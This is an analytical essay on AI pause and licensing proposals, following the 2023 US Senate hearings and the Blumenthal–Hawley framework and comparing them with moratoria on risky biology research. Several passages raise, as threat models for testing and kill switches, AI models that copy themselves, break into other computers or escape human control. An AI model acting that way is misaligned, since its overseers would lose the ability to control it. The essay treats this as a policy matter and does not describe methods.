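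IBM's Montgomery instead proposed "precision regulation", which would govern particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself, with the strictest rules for the riskiest uses. Companies would also have to assess the effects of risky systems and disclose how they had trained them. She approved of the European Union's planned AI Act, which banned some uses outright. Hirono objected that the same tool can write a joke or help with election fraud, and she did not see how a rule on uses would separate the two. Montgomery's approach would reach banks, employers and campaigns that misuse a harmless model, but it would not require anyone to decide whether a dangerous model should be built or sold. Montgomery told Senator Lindsey Graham of South Carolina that she did not think a new agency was necessary, but later told Booker that she could absolutely imagine a need for one.

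### Before training or before release

Altman told Hawley that a model should pass safety standards before training, and told Kennedy that it should pass tests before deployment. A model cannot pass standards before it exists, so he may have misspoken in the first answer. In his opening statement he had suggested licensing and testing for both "development and release", and the most sensible reading of his testimony is that a company would need a licence to train a very capable model, and the model would need to pass tests before release.

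The senators compared AI licensing to nuclear and drug regulation, which require approval at different stages. Graham said that nobody can just decide to build a nuclear power plant, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has to license it. Senator Peter Welch of Vermont repeated the comparison, and Altman called it "a great analogy". A reactor licence comes before construction, so the equivalent for AI would be permission to train. A drug company can make a new drug and study it for years before seeking approval to sell it, so Marcus's FDA-style review would take place when the model was finished. The developer would have to make a safety case and explain why the benefits outweigh the harms, and qualified outsiders would judge whether it had done enough.

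| Where the gate stands | Comparison at the hearing | What the judge can examine | What can go wrong anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Reactor licence | Earlier models, the developer's plans and its security | The new model has abilities that nobody predicted |
| Before wide release | Drug approval | The finished model | Thieves copy the model, staff misuse it, or it escapes before the test; other people add tools to it later |
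| After release | Marcus's power to recall | What people actually do with the model | Some harm comes before the recall, and nobody can recall published weights |

Altman's examples call for tests at different stages. A model that could help make a biological weapon causes harm mainly through the people who use it, so a test before release is soon enough, provided that nobody steals the model first. A model that can copy itself and escape is dangerous as soon as it is running on its developer's machines, so a test only before deployment may come too late. Yet Altman gave Kennedy this ability as an example of what to test for before deployment. He seemed aware of the difficulty when he spoke to Hawley of a worry that OpenAI would "create something dangerous even in that process", meaning training.

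Neither comparison is exact. Engineers can work out a good deal about a reactor from its design, whereas Marcus told the senators that even the makers of AI models don't entirely understand how the models work. A regulator approving a training run would have to judge mostly from the previous model. Graham liked the reactor licence but also said that nuclear power could be one of the solutions to climate change, which hints at what would be lost if licensing were so strict that hardly anyone built reactors.

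Unlike a drug, a model changes after approval when somebody connects it to new tools, as the builders of Auto-GPT did. One user can also harm many other people with a model, whereas a drug mostly harms the person who takes it. The recall power that Marcus proposed would address part of this. According to Hendrix's transcript, he told the senators that companies had withdrawn two earlier chatbots, Tay and Meta's Galactica, after they caused trouble. Microsoft had not withdrawn Sydney, a chatbot that advised a journalist to get a divorce, and this decision helped persuade Marcus to turn from technical writing to policy.

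His distinction between one million users and 100 million fits the medical comparison well, because drug trials also begin with small groups. Suppose, hypothetically, that a fault in a model seriously harms one user in ten million. The chance that it harms anyone is about 10 percent with one million users and about 63 percent with ten million. The expected number of victims is one with ten million users and ten with 100 million. A company that paused at ten million users would more likely than not find the fault, after about one victim instead of ten, if somebody noticed and reported the case.

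A staged release works for harms that fall on users one at a time. If the danger is that a single user makes a pathogen, the first case may already be the catastrophe, and limiting the release only makes it less likely that such a person is among the users. Marcus was mostly worried about misinformation, bad medical advice and cybercrime, for which a staged release is a reasonable safeguard.

### GPT-4's six months

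Altman mentioned GPT-4's delayed release three times. In his opening statement, he said OpenAI had spent over six months on evaluations, outside red teaming and dangerous-capability testing before releasing the model. He told Coons the release came "well over 6 months" after training, and told Hawley that OpenAI had waited "more than 6 months". The claim is Altman's own, though he made it under oath.

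If this account is accurate, it shows that a leading company could keep a finished model off the market for about as long as the letter's proposed pause, without a law or an agreement with its rivals. This weakens Montgomery's doubt that a pause would be practical, at least for release. OpenAI's position did make the wait easier. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, so the wait must have begun by the middle of September 2022. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November, which gave it a hugely popular product in the meantime.

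The delay is much weaker evidence about pausing training, because it began after training had ended. It also wasn't clearly a gate. Altman told Coons that OpenAI had used the period partly for "deciding also what the standards were going to be", and a company that sets its standards after seeing the model can choose ones the model will meet. Altman did not say what result would have kept GPT-4 off the market, so an outsider can't tell whether the model passed a gate or would have been launched anyway. The same remark also weakens his objection to the letter, because by his own account OpenAI held GPT-4 back for six months and wrote standards while it waited.

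The length of a test period is also weak evidence of what the testers found. Altman claimed that GPT-4 was more likely to be truthful and to refuse harmful requests than any other widely deployed model of similar capability, a modest claim because there were few such models. Senator Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota said her office had asked ChatGPT to write a tweet about long queues at a polling place in her state, and the tweet directed voters to an invented address, 1234 Elm Street. She did not say which model had written it, so it is not a fair test of GPT-4. Altman replied that OpenAI had policies on what its models would refuse to write, and that it monitored use closely enough to notice someone producing many such tweets. Such monitoring works only after release. Auto-GPT also appeared after release, and months of testing GPT-4 alone would not have shown what the model could do when combined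 with other people's software.

### Agencies that fail

Durbin said he could not recall large companies ever coming before the Senate to plead for regulation. At the end of the hearing, Blumenthal said many industries claim to favour rules and then dislike every actual rule, though he thought these witnesses were sincere. By 2025 Altman was calling prior government approval of models "disastrous", as Tech Brew's *Sam Altman changes his tune in the Senate* (2025) reported.

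Several people at the hearing doubted that an agency would work if Congress created one. When Welch asked about the perils, Marcus named regulatory capture, in which an agency ends up serving the companies it is supposed to control. He described something like greenwashing, in which the rules would look strict but their only effect would be to drive out small companies that couldn't afford to comply. Altman shared the concern for small companies and said that the pressure should be on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead. Hawley said that agencies usually come under the control of the people they are meant to watch, and had done so for a hundred years.

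A regulator can come to depend on the companies it licenses without anyone having bad motives. Kennedy asked Altman to send him the information about his proposed tests, and Altman agreed. When Kennedy asked whether he would be qualified to administer the rules, Altman said, "I love my current job," and offered to recommend other people. An agency that began this way would have taken its tests and some of its staff from a company it was going to license. Yet it might have had little choice in 2023, when the developers employed so many of the people who knew how to test a frontier model.

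Blumenthal was more worried that a regulator would be too weak. He said Congress could create ten new agencies, but if they lacked money and scientific expertise, the companies' scientists would "run circles around them". He said he could think of five failures for every success in government regulation, and he named the FDA and the IAEA, which Marcus and Altman had just held up as models, among the agencies that had sometimes failed. Coons had already said that existing regulators lacked resources and legal powers, and Montgomery, who wanted to rely on them, agreed.

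These warnings matter more for a gate than for a timed pause, because an agency that is captured or lacks expertise will pass models it should have stopped. A timed pause ends on a fixed date without an agency ruling, although companies can still lobby against starting or renewing one. Nobody at the hearing made this argument for a timed pause, although Hawley distrusted agencies and had asked about a pause.

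Hawley proposed instead that Congress give anyone harmed by generative AI a right to sue the developer in federal court, which would require neither a new agency nor a safety test. Altman thought that people could already sue OpenAI, but he welcomed clearer laws. Marcus did not want to rule out lawsuits, but he said that they could take a decade or more and that existing law had gaps, for instance on large-scale misinformation. Hawley answered that the threat alone was powerful, and asked how IBM would like a suit for $100 billion. A threat of that size might well delay a risky release, but only if the company expected victims to be able to prove what had harmed them, and expected to lose more in court than it would earn from the release.

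## The later Senate hearings of 2023 and the licensing plan

Blumenthal and Hawley's subcommittee held two more hearings on AI that year. On 25 July 2023 it heard Dario Amodei of Anthropic and two computer scientists who had signed the pause letter, Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. On 12 September it heard Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft; William Dally, the chief scientist of the chip maker Nvidia; and Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University.

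Four days before the July hearing, seven companies, including Anthropic, had made voluntary safety commitments at the White House. Blumenthal welcomed them but called them "unspecific and unenforceable", and said he wanted to write enforceable laws. By September he and Hawley had published a plan for licensing AI developers.

### Amodei's tests

Amodei (2023), in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, asked Congress to make new models pass "a rigorous battery of safety tests" during development and before release. Testers would examine a model at regular checkpoints during training, so the developer could address a dangerous ability before training went too far. This eases a problem in Altman's May testimony, because a half-trained model already exists to be tested. Testing at checkpoints can also reveal abilities that are dangerous inside the company, such as escaping human control,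 which Amodei wanted the tests to cover.

Under his plan, a model that failed would stay off the market until it passed, with no time limit. He suggested that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, oversee the process, with outside testers and the government's national security experts doing some of the work. At the hearing, he said he would accept either a new agency or an existing one, as long as Congress acted fast.

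Amodei acknowledged that strict standards might cause "a substantial slowdown in AI development", and that this "may be a necessary outcome". He hoped that companies would instead compete to be the first able to deploy the next generation of models safely. He did not want the United States to give up the technology, because he thought that doing so would hand it to adversaries and that safety research often needs powerful models.

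Amodei's urgency came from the risk of biological weapons. Anthropic had spent six months with biosecurity experts studying whether AI could help people make them by supplying specialised knowledge that isn't in textbooks or on Google. Models then could fill in some of the missing steps, "incompletely and unreliably". Amodei extrapolated a substantial risk that models could fill in all of them within two to three years unless developers added safeguards. He told Hawley to aim for 2025 or 2026, with some chance of 2024.

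He based the extrapolation on three trends. The number of chips used to train a model was growing two to five times a year, chip speed was doubling every one to two years, and the efficiency of training methods was doubling about every year. Together, these multiply to roughly 6 to 20 times a year, or 32 to 400 times in two years. This growth supports his advice to write rules for the models of two or three years ahead. It is much weaker evidence for his prediction about biology, because nobody knew how much more training a model would need to master the missing steps. Still, several developers took precautions in 2025, close to his schedule. They did so because they could not rule out the danger, which is a lower standard than the complete help he had predicted.

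The plan depended on tests that barely existed. Amodei said the science of testing AI was in its infancy, and that without good measurement the whole regulatory apparatus would be "a rubber stamp". Blumenthal recalled hearing that one company had used graduate students for biological tests, while Anthropic had hired leading experts for the same work. He asked whether the law should set qualifications for testers. Amodei agreed that testers needed a very high level of expertise, but thought it more important that regulators be able to replace a test once they learned that it didn't work. He compared testing AI to judging the safety of aircraft a few years after the invention of flight.

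### Recalls and published weights

Amodei expected that even good testers would pass a dangerous model "at least once, and unfortunately, perhaps repeatedly". Some faults are hard to find until a developer releases a model widely, and by then the public is exposed to them. He therefore also wanted a power to recall models.

Russell's main proposal was recall. He supported licensing, outside testing and a national agency, but told the senators that no agency could match the developers' resources. By his figures, start-ups working on artificial general intelligence were receiving about $10 billion a month, some ten times the budget of the National Science Foundation. Forced recalls would make the companies spend some of that money on safety. If a model broke certain rules, for example by defaming a real person or helping terrorists build a biological weapon, the government would remove it from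 the market until its developer could show that it would never break them again. A company might go out of business while it waited, so it would have a strong reason to understand its models before selling them.

Russell's rule is a capability gate applied after release. The condition for returning to the market is extremely demanding, since Russell himself said that the internal workings of these models "remain a mystery". Taken literally, the rule could have removed every chatbot of 2023 from the market after its first false statement about a real person, with no known way back. Russell seemed willing to accept this, saying that the difficulty of preventing such behaviour was "no excuse". He pointed to nuclear engineering, where by his account the tolerated rate of major core accidents had fallen from one in 10,000 years to one in 10 million as understanding improved. But a recall would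 come too late for the worst item on his list, helping terrorists, because they would already have the instructions. He also wanted a kill switch that operators would have to use if a system broke into other computers or copied itself.

Amodei pointed out that a developer loses this kind of control once it publishes a model's weights. Bengio worried that people would take a published model and retrain it, for instance to spread propaganda before an election, for far less than the roughly $100 million the original training cost. His "immediate fix" was "to avoid releasing more of these pretrained large models". He thought governments could enforce this because so few companies could make such models.

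Bengio's proposal was the closest to a moratorium of all those made in July. It had no end date and covered publication but not training. Later in the hearing he described something more like a gate, in which the government would define dangerous systems and ensure that experts carefully evaluated future systems before release. Amodei thought the open models published so far posed fairly limited risks, but he was worried about those of the next two to three years.

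Bengio also wanted licences for the people and organisations that build powerful AI. Licence holders would have standard duties to assess and reduce harm, independent auditors would check on them, and the government would restrict systems whose risk was unacceptable. He said that by his calculations the right regulation might make a "rogue AI", one acting against human interests, about 100 times less likely to appear. He didn't explain the calculation to the senators, so the figure is best read as a strong opinion. Because some developers would ignore any rule, he also asked for non-profit laboratories, overseen by several countries, to work on defences.

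### One remark about a pause

Nobody asked a witness about a pause at either hearing. The Senate Judiciary Committee's record of the July hearing contains only one mention of a pause, which Blumenthal made while talking about training American workers. He noted that some experts had written in favour of pausing AI development and said, "I don't think it's going to happen." He compared the industry to a gold rush with no rules and hardly any law enforcement, then asked which countries were closest to the United States in AI.

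Bengio and Russell did not respond to the remark, but Russell's answer about other countries weakens one common objection to a pause. He named Britain as the closest competitor and said that Americans had "slightly overstated" the current threat from China, which he had visited a month earlier. He said Chinese developers had mostly built "copycat systems" that were not nearly as good as American ones. If he was right, the United States could probably have paused for six months in the summer of 2023 without losing its lead. Repeating the pause would have been riskier, since Russell also said that China was determined to lead and was probably investing more public money than the United States.

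By the September hearing, the senators were discussing who should need a licence. No one at the hearing mentioned a pause, though the six-month pause proposed in the letter would have ended less than two weeks later.

### The Blumenthal–Hawley framework

The two senators published their framework, an outline for a future law, a few days before that hearing. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, listed five parts in its summary. Licensing came first, and the others covered legal liability, national security, transparency, and protection for consumers and children.

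A new independent oversight body would run the licensing. According to DailyAI's *Senators propose licensing for powerful or “high risk” AI models* (2023), companies would need a licence to develop "sophisticated general purpose AI models (e.g. GPT-4)" or models for high-risk situations, such as facial recognition. Akin Gump's *Sens. Richard Bluementhal (D-CT) and Josh Hawley (R-MO) Unveil Bipartisan AI Framework* (2023) says they would have to register with the body, and Crowell & Moring's *Oversight of AI* says the body could audit any company that applied for a licence. Infradapt's *Senators Call for Government Oversight and Licensing of ChatGPT-Level AI* (2023), a technology vendor's summary, adds that applicants would have to test their models before deployment.

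The outline would have barred an unlicensed company from working on such models until the oversight body granted it a licence. It left later legislation or that body to decide what test results to require. Unless Congress added a standard, then, a company could have met a duty to run tests without its model having to pass any particular test.

The plan also included Hawley's preferred remedy, letting people harmed by an AI system sue the company. Crowell & Moring note that the senators wanted to clarify that Section 230, which shields websites from liability for what their users post, does not cover AI. Blumenthal had argued in July that private lawsuits are a good check on agencies that fall under the influence of the industries they regulate.

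The senators had GPT-4 as an example of what to license, but they still needed a definition. Senator Jon Ossoff pressed the September witnesses on whether the law should cover whichever models were the most powerful at the time, or every model above a fixed level of ability. The first rule would stop covering older models as better ones appeared, even if the older models were still dangerous. The second would cover more developers as powerful models became cheaper to build.

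Smith said that many people were still trying to answer that question. He contrasted GPT-4 with a small model built by a university researcher. GPT-4 might do 10,000 things well, and only a handful of companies could afford to build it. The small model might do only four things well, but if one of them was designing a virus that could spread around the world, it would need controls too. A compute threshold would not cover the small model, and a capability threshold would cover it only if somebody thought to test it.

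### A licence to develop or a licence to deploy

Smith was the framework's most prominent supporter from the industry. In written testimony quoted in Microsoft's *Developing and deploying AI responsibly* (2023), he called it "a strong and positive step". He told Blumenthal that licensing was indispensable for the most advanced models and the riskiest applications but couldn't solve every problem. Existing agencies, he said, would also have to learn to assess AI in their own fields.

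Ossoff asked Smith whether a company would need the licence to train, sell or use a model. Smith said it should "mostly" be a licence to deploy. Developers might have to tell an independent authority when a training run began and ended, but they would not need its permission. He compared this with Boeing, which can build a new aeroplane but can't sell it to an airline until the Federal Aviation Administration certifies that it is safe. A future "GPT-12" would likewise need certification before release.

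That is a considerably weaker rule than a licence to develop, because a company could finish a dangerous model without government approval. Microsoft also had an interest in the stage at which a licence was required, because it was a major investor in OpenAI. Hawley, citing press reports in July, put its stake at close to 49 percent.

Smith also proposed "safety brakes" for AI that controls critical infrastructure such as the electricity grid or water supply. They would work like a household circuit breaker, which cuts the current when something goes wrong. Such a brake would stop one running system but would not affect the development of new models.

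Hawley's questions about Bing Chat, Microsoft's chatbot, gave a real example for judging how much a test before deployment would have caught. In February 2023 the chatbot had urged a New York Times journalist to leave his wife, an incident Marcus had described in May. Smith said that only about 20,000 people had access at the time, that the journalist had spent two hours trying to break the system, and that Microsoft had fixed the problem by the next day. He added that "technology does require real users". Hawley replied that he did not want children to be Microsoft's guinea pigs, and asked Smith to raise the minimum age from 13. Smith wouldn't commit to that. He said he wasn't asking for trust because "that's why you have a licensing obligation", and Hawley pointed out that no such obligation existed.

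A small release exposed the fault while few people were using the product, which supports Smith's case. But Microsoft's own checks had missed it, and a regulator relying on the same checks would have licensed the chatbot. A licence alone would therefore not have addressed Hawley's concern.

### Dally's and Hartzog's objections

Dally thought the government should regulate what people do with AI. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record of the September hearing, he called uncontrollable general AI "science fiction" and said people would always decide how much power to give a model. He thought a person should stand between a model's output and any grave harm an error could cause. He accepted stricter licensing for services in high-risk fields such as medicine, but not for a program that sets the temperature of a building.

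His safeguard works for accidents in a hospital or a power station, but it does nothing about the danger Amodei had described in July, in which the person between the model's output and the harm is the attacker.

Dally also argued that a rule against creating models would fail. He said that no country controlled a "chokepoint" in AI and that people who could not build models in the United States would build them elsewhere. A finished model fits on a large USB drive. Amodei had told the same subcommittee that chips and the machines for making them were bottlenecks, and the Biden administration was already blocking sales of some advanced chips to China. Nvidia sold such chips, so it stood to lose from the controls that Dally thought would not work.

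The USB drive example is an argument against his own approach. Ossoff asked how anyone could know who had loaded a small model onto an offline device, and Hartzog agreed that there were limits to what anyone could know. Officials are more likely to notice the training of a frontier model than what somebody does with a copy at home.

Hartzog had the opposite complaint, that licensing and testing might be too weak. He called audits, assessments and certifications necessary "half measures" that companies turn into box-ticking while leaving their business models intact. He wanted firm legal duties on companies, liability for badly designed systems, and outright bans on some practices, including emotion recognition, predictive policing, and face scanning and similar surveillance in public places. He argued that a system that can't be made safe shouldn't exist, and that legislators who begin with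 guardrails never ask whether a particular system should exist at all.

Congress would impose these bans with no end date. Hartzog aimed them at surveillance and discrimination and did not propose to stop the training of frontier models. But his warning about box-ticking applies to the framework, because a company can complete every procedure an agency requires and still sell something harmful.

### What became of the framework

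Blumenthal told the September hearing that he hoped for legislation by the end of the year. He had also said he hoped to have a detailed proposal by then, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation*. Senator Kennedy doubted that Congress was "nearly ready" to write a bill that looked designed on purpose, and expected "baby steps". He was promoting a much simpler bill that would require companies to tell consumers when AI had made something and who owned the AI. Even Smith thought many details still needed work. In GeekWire's *Microsoft president Brad Smith supports plan for AI safety brakes*, he described the framework as the stage before a blueprint, with the house still to be built.

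Congress did not pass the licensing plan. AGORA, a database of AI laws and proposals, lists it as not enacted in its entry *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act*, based on a copy from September 2024. The plan had support from both parties and from one of the largest technology companies, but the September hearing ended without an agreed answer to Ossoff's questions about which models needed a licence and at what stage.

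### Altman's return in 2025

Altman testified in the Senate again on 8 May 2025, this time before the Commerce Committee, chaired by Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican. Cruz asked how much it would harm America's chances in the AI race to follow the European Union in adopting a heavy-handed system of prior government approval. Altman said it would be "disastrous". He wanted a single, light federal framework, because he said companies would struggle to comply with 50 different sets of state rules while moving as fast as the competition required.

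Altman had asked Congress for a licensing agency two years earlier, and Tech Brew ran a headline saying that he had changed his tune. In his defence, his plan would not have covered the models of 2023, and he was already worried about losing ground to China. Cruz had also asked him about a heavy-handed system, which few people would defend.

But his own 2023 plan required prior approval, with the ability to help create new biological agents as one possible threshold. He dropped the plan just as the models were approaching that threshold.

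The table gives the positions that the nine witnesses took in 2023.

| Witness | Timed pause | Gate before or during training | Gate before release | Rules on use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman (May) | Against | Licence above a set level of capability | Safety tests and independent audits | Not among his three main proposals |
| Montgomery (May) | Doubted that it was practical | None proposed | None proposed; companies would assess risky systems | Yes, strictest for the riskiest uses |
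| Marcus (May) | Signed the letter, but thought a pause unrealistic | Unsure that the next model needed to wait | Safety review before wide release | Monitoring and recall after release |
| Amodei (July) | Not asked | Tests at checkpoints during training | Tests that a model must pass | Labels on AI-generated content |
| Bengio (July) | Signed the letter; not asked | Licences for developers | Evaluation first; no more publication of large models for now | Heavy penalties for counterfeiting people |
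| Russell (July) | Signed the letter; not asked | Supported licensing in general | Outside testing, then forced recall of models that break the rules | No AI that can decide to kill |
| Smith (September) | Not asked | Notice of training runs, without a need for permission | Licence to deploy | Licences for high-risk uses; safety brakes |
| Dally (September) | Not asked | Against | Only for high-risk applications | Yes, with a person in control of critical decisions |
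| Hartzog (September) | Not asked | None proposed; some systems should not exist | Thought audits and certificates insufficient | Bans on some practices, and firm duties on companies |

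## How timed pauses ended in biology

Since 1974, biologists have several times stopped experiments they feared were dangerous, and the US government has twice suspended funding for such work. Advocates of an AI pause cite these halts as precedents, as the Future of Life Institute did when it defended its letter. Only one of the halts had a fixed end date, and it lasted six times as long as planned. The others were to continue until somebody had written rules or assessed the danger.

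### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, making recombinant DNA. They usually copied it inside *E. coli*, a bacterium that also lives in the human gut. If a bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus escaped the lab, it might spread among people.

In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, a letter to *Science* dated 26 July 1974, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues asked scientists worldwide to defer two types of experiment. One gave bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself, such as the small rings found in bacteria. The 11 signatories, several of whom worked with recombinant DNA, wanted other experiments with animal DNA weighed carefully but not stopped.

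They set no end date for the halt, which was to last until scientists had "better evaluated" the hazards or had adequate ways to stop the molecules spreading. At the end of the letter they put the condition more weakly, asking colleagues to wait until "attempts" had been made to evaluate the hazards and there was "some resolution" of the open questions. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, to set up a committee to study the hazards and write guidelines, and called for an international meeting early in 1975. Many scientists protested, but everyone observed the moratorium, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

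About 150 scientists met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975. They still knew very little about the hazards, and Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, admitted that estimates of risk would be "difficult and intuitive at first". The participants still agreed that most of the work should resume, with four levels of containment matched to the estimated risk. Precautions ranged from wearing laboratory coats and not eating at the bench to working behind air locks and showering on the way out. For riskier experiments, researchers also had to use bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. DNA from mammals and birds needed stricter containment than DNA from fish or frogs, because it was more likely to carry a virus that could infect people.

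To pass this gate, a researcher had to contain an experiment well enough for the harm it might plausibly do, but didn't have to prove it harmless. The organisers expected to revise the containment levels as evidence came in. Some experiments remained on hold, including those using DNA from the most dangerous pathogens.

Accounts of the halt's length differ because it ended in stages. It lasted seven months if we count only to the conference. Grady (2012), in *Scientists to Pause Research on Deadly Strain of Bird Flu*, dates it from 1974 to 1976, when NIH issued its guidelines. The pause led directly to these rules, since scientists who wanted to get back to work had a strong reason to agree on them. NIH did not propose a replacement until August 2026, when its *Request for Comment* (2026) outlined a policy that would cover all biohazards.

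### Bird flu

H5N1 bird flu often kills the people it infects but rarely spreads between them. Two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin and Tokyo, altered the virus so that it could spread between ferrets. On 20 January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a 60-day pause on research that would make H5N1 more transmissible in mammals, "to allow time for international discussion" (Bio-IT World's *Flu Researchers Voluntarily Pause* (2012)). The chair of the US government's biosecurity advisory board had promoted the idea along with Fouchier and Kawaoka, according to CIDRAP's *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies*.

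The 60-day pause was due to end on 20 March 2012, but the researchers extended it so that authorities could review safety and security at the laboratories. In October, *The pause on avian H5N1 influenza virus transmission research should be ended* (Fouchier, García-Sastre and Kawaoka, 2012) argued that some countries had met the necessary conditions and that work there should resume. The signatories ended the pause on 23 January 2013, after 369 days.

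*Transmission Studies Resume for Avian Flu* (Fouchier, García-Sastre and colleagues, 2013), the letter that ended the researchers' pause, gives its aims as explaining the benefits of the research, describing the safety measures, and giving governments time to review their policies. The first two are mostly persuasion. Work could restart without any new findings about the virus, and the researchers themselves judged whether they had met the aims.

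They did accept one outside condition, that work could resume only in countries that had decided on their rules. This excluded the United States and any research it funded abroad, a real restriction because the United States was the largest funder of influenza research, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Controversial bird flu research to resume*. The rules varied by country. Canada required level 4, the highest level of containment. Fouchier and colleagues reported that the Dutch government's advisers had found the enhanced level 3 conditions in his original permit still adequate, so the pause delayed his work by a year without tightening containment. In the United States, the pause led to a new federal framework for deciding which H5N1 transmission studies to fund.

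### The funding pause of 2014

On 17 October 2014, after a series of accidents at its laboratories, the US government stopped new funding for some gain-of-function research, which makes a pathogen more harmful or more contagious. The halt covered influenza and the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS. Agency heads could exempt urgent work. The government only encouraged researchers with existing grants or other funding to stop.

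The U.S. Government (2014) planned to end the pause once it adopted a new policy. It allowed six months for an expert board and a scientific conference to advise on the policy and three months to write it, and aimed to finish in less than a year. The pause lasted three years and two months. Officials had recommended guidance by 9 January 2017, but the health department didn't issue its final framework until 19 December, when NIH lifted the pause.

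Under the new framework, a multidisciplinary panel reviewed each risky proposal before the health department decided whether to fund it, according to NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017). The review covered work that would enhance any pathogen likely both to spread uncontrollably and to cause serious illness or death, not only the three kinds of virus in the pause. The pause did lead to a gate, because it couldn't end without one. It doesn't seem to have made officials hurry, since the people losing research time were virologists, who could not write the policy.

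### The order of May 2025

A stricter policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The day before, President Trump signed an order to revise or replace it and to suspend federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function research" at least until the new version was complete. The White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025) set three main deadlines, and the government missed all of them:

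- **New rules on buying synthetic DNA were due within 90 days, by 3 August 2025.** The government issued them on 5 November 2026, 15 months late, according to 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*.
- **The new research policy was due within 120 days, by 2 September 2025.** It is dated 20 July 2026, more than ten months late.
- **A strategy for research without federal funding was due within 180 days, by 1 November 2025.** The July 2026 policy left the matter for a working group to explore, and the law firm Jones Day (2026) was still describing it that way on 17 November.

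The suspension continues under the new policy until the agencies have issued guidance and set up a review body. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) gives agencies 180 days to issue the guidance, while NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) gives them 120. On the longer schedule, the suspension could last until mid-January 2027, over 20 months after the order.

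The replacement policy bars federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. Projects that might produce such results go to a single independent body, which must be satisfied that the work falls outside the ban and should make its recommendation within 90 days where practicable. The 2017 framework let officials fund some work of this kind after review. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* explains that under the new policy, better safeguards cannot make a banned project eligible.

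This gives some support to Barnett's worry, in the 2023 debate about pausing AI, that temporary halts become permanent. The ban's boundary is also unclear. A project is banned if it has a "substantial risk" of producing a listed outcome, but can go to review if it "could potentially" produce one. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some supporters of tighter regulation feared the vague wording would confuse researchers. A researcher who fails to recognise and report banned work can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

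### A pause designed with a gate behind it

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genomes he had edited when they were embryos. The twins could pass these changes on to their children. Four months later, in *Nature*, Eric Lander and 17 colleagues, including Paul Berg, proposed a moratorium that combined a date with conditions.

For a fixed period, perhaps five years, no country would allow anyone to use heritable editing to produce a child. Laboratory research could continue. After that, each country could choose its own course, but before allowing a particular use it would have to:

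1. announce its intention and consult other countries for perhaps two years;
2. evaluate openly whether the use was justified;
3. establish that there was broad agreement in its own society.

This design answers Altman's question to the Senate about what happens when the pause runs out. The end of the five years would not by itself permit heritable editing, so a country that did nothing would continue without it. Each government would still judge its own case, though, and "broad agreement" is hard to measure. Countries did not adopt the plan as an international agreement, so nobody knows whether they would have kept to the conditions.

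If the five years had begun in March 2019, they would have ended in March 2024. In May 2025 the International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy, the American Society of Gene and Cell Therapy, and a trade group, the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, called for a ten-year moratorium on heritable editing, which they said was not yet safe. Companies could support this with little loss of business, because the gene therapies they sell make changes to a patient's own cells that are not meant to be inherited.

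### Planned and actual length

| Halt | Planned length | Actual length | Exit condition | What replaced it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | None set; a meeting early in 1975 | 7 months to the conference, about 2 years to the NIH guidelines | Hazards better evaluated, or adequate containment | Containment matched to risk; some experiments still deferred |
| H5N1 transmission, 2012 | 60 days | 369 days | At first the date, later the review of policies in each country | National rules, which differed |
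| Gain-of-function funding, 2014 | Under 1 year | 3 years 2 months | A new federal policy | Review of each proposal before funding |
| Gain-of-function funding, 2025 | At least 120 days, if the policy came on time | Over 14 months to the policy, after which the suspension continued | A new policy, then guidance and a review body as well | A ban, with review of borderline projects |
| Heritable editing, 2019 proposal | Perhaps 5 years | Not adopted | The date, then conditions in each country | Nothing, as it never began |
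| Heritable editing, 2025 proposal | 10 years | Not adopted as an international agreement | The date | Nothing so far |

The H5N1 pause and the two funding halts each lasted more than three times as long as planned. Three cases are too few for a reliable rate, but a six-month AI pause that overran in the same proportion would last between about a year and a half and three years. That would weaken one of the letter's best defences, because overhang is small after six months but could be large after three years.

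The recombinant-DNA scientists kept closest to schedule. They held their meeting on the planned date, but they had not set a date for the halt to end.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

In both fields, a pause requires agreement from a small number of parties. Forty researchers could speak for much of the work on H5N1 transmission, and only a few companies can train a frontier model.

The biologists at Asilomar wanted knowledge, which they could get while keeping the organism contained in a laboratory. An AI company, by contrast, earns money by letting customers use its model. Containment like Asilomar's might suit training and internal testing, but strict containment would prevent the release that pays for that work.

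Waiting also costs AI companies much more. In 1975 Berg and colleagues wrote that recombinant DNA had no practical application yet. By 2023 AI start-ups were already attracting huge investment, as Russell told the Senate. The flu researchers wanted to restart after eight months, but they still waited for governments to decide. A company that decides when to end its own halt, as Anthropic did with its delay of late 2026, would lose far more by waiting that long.

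Many of the flu researchers also had a practical reason to wait, because they depended on public money. NIH can make safety rules a condition of every grant, as it has done with the recombinant-DNA guidelines (NIH, 2026). A government cannot impose rules this way on a company that trains models with private investment.

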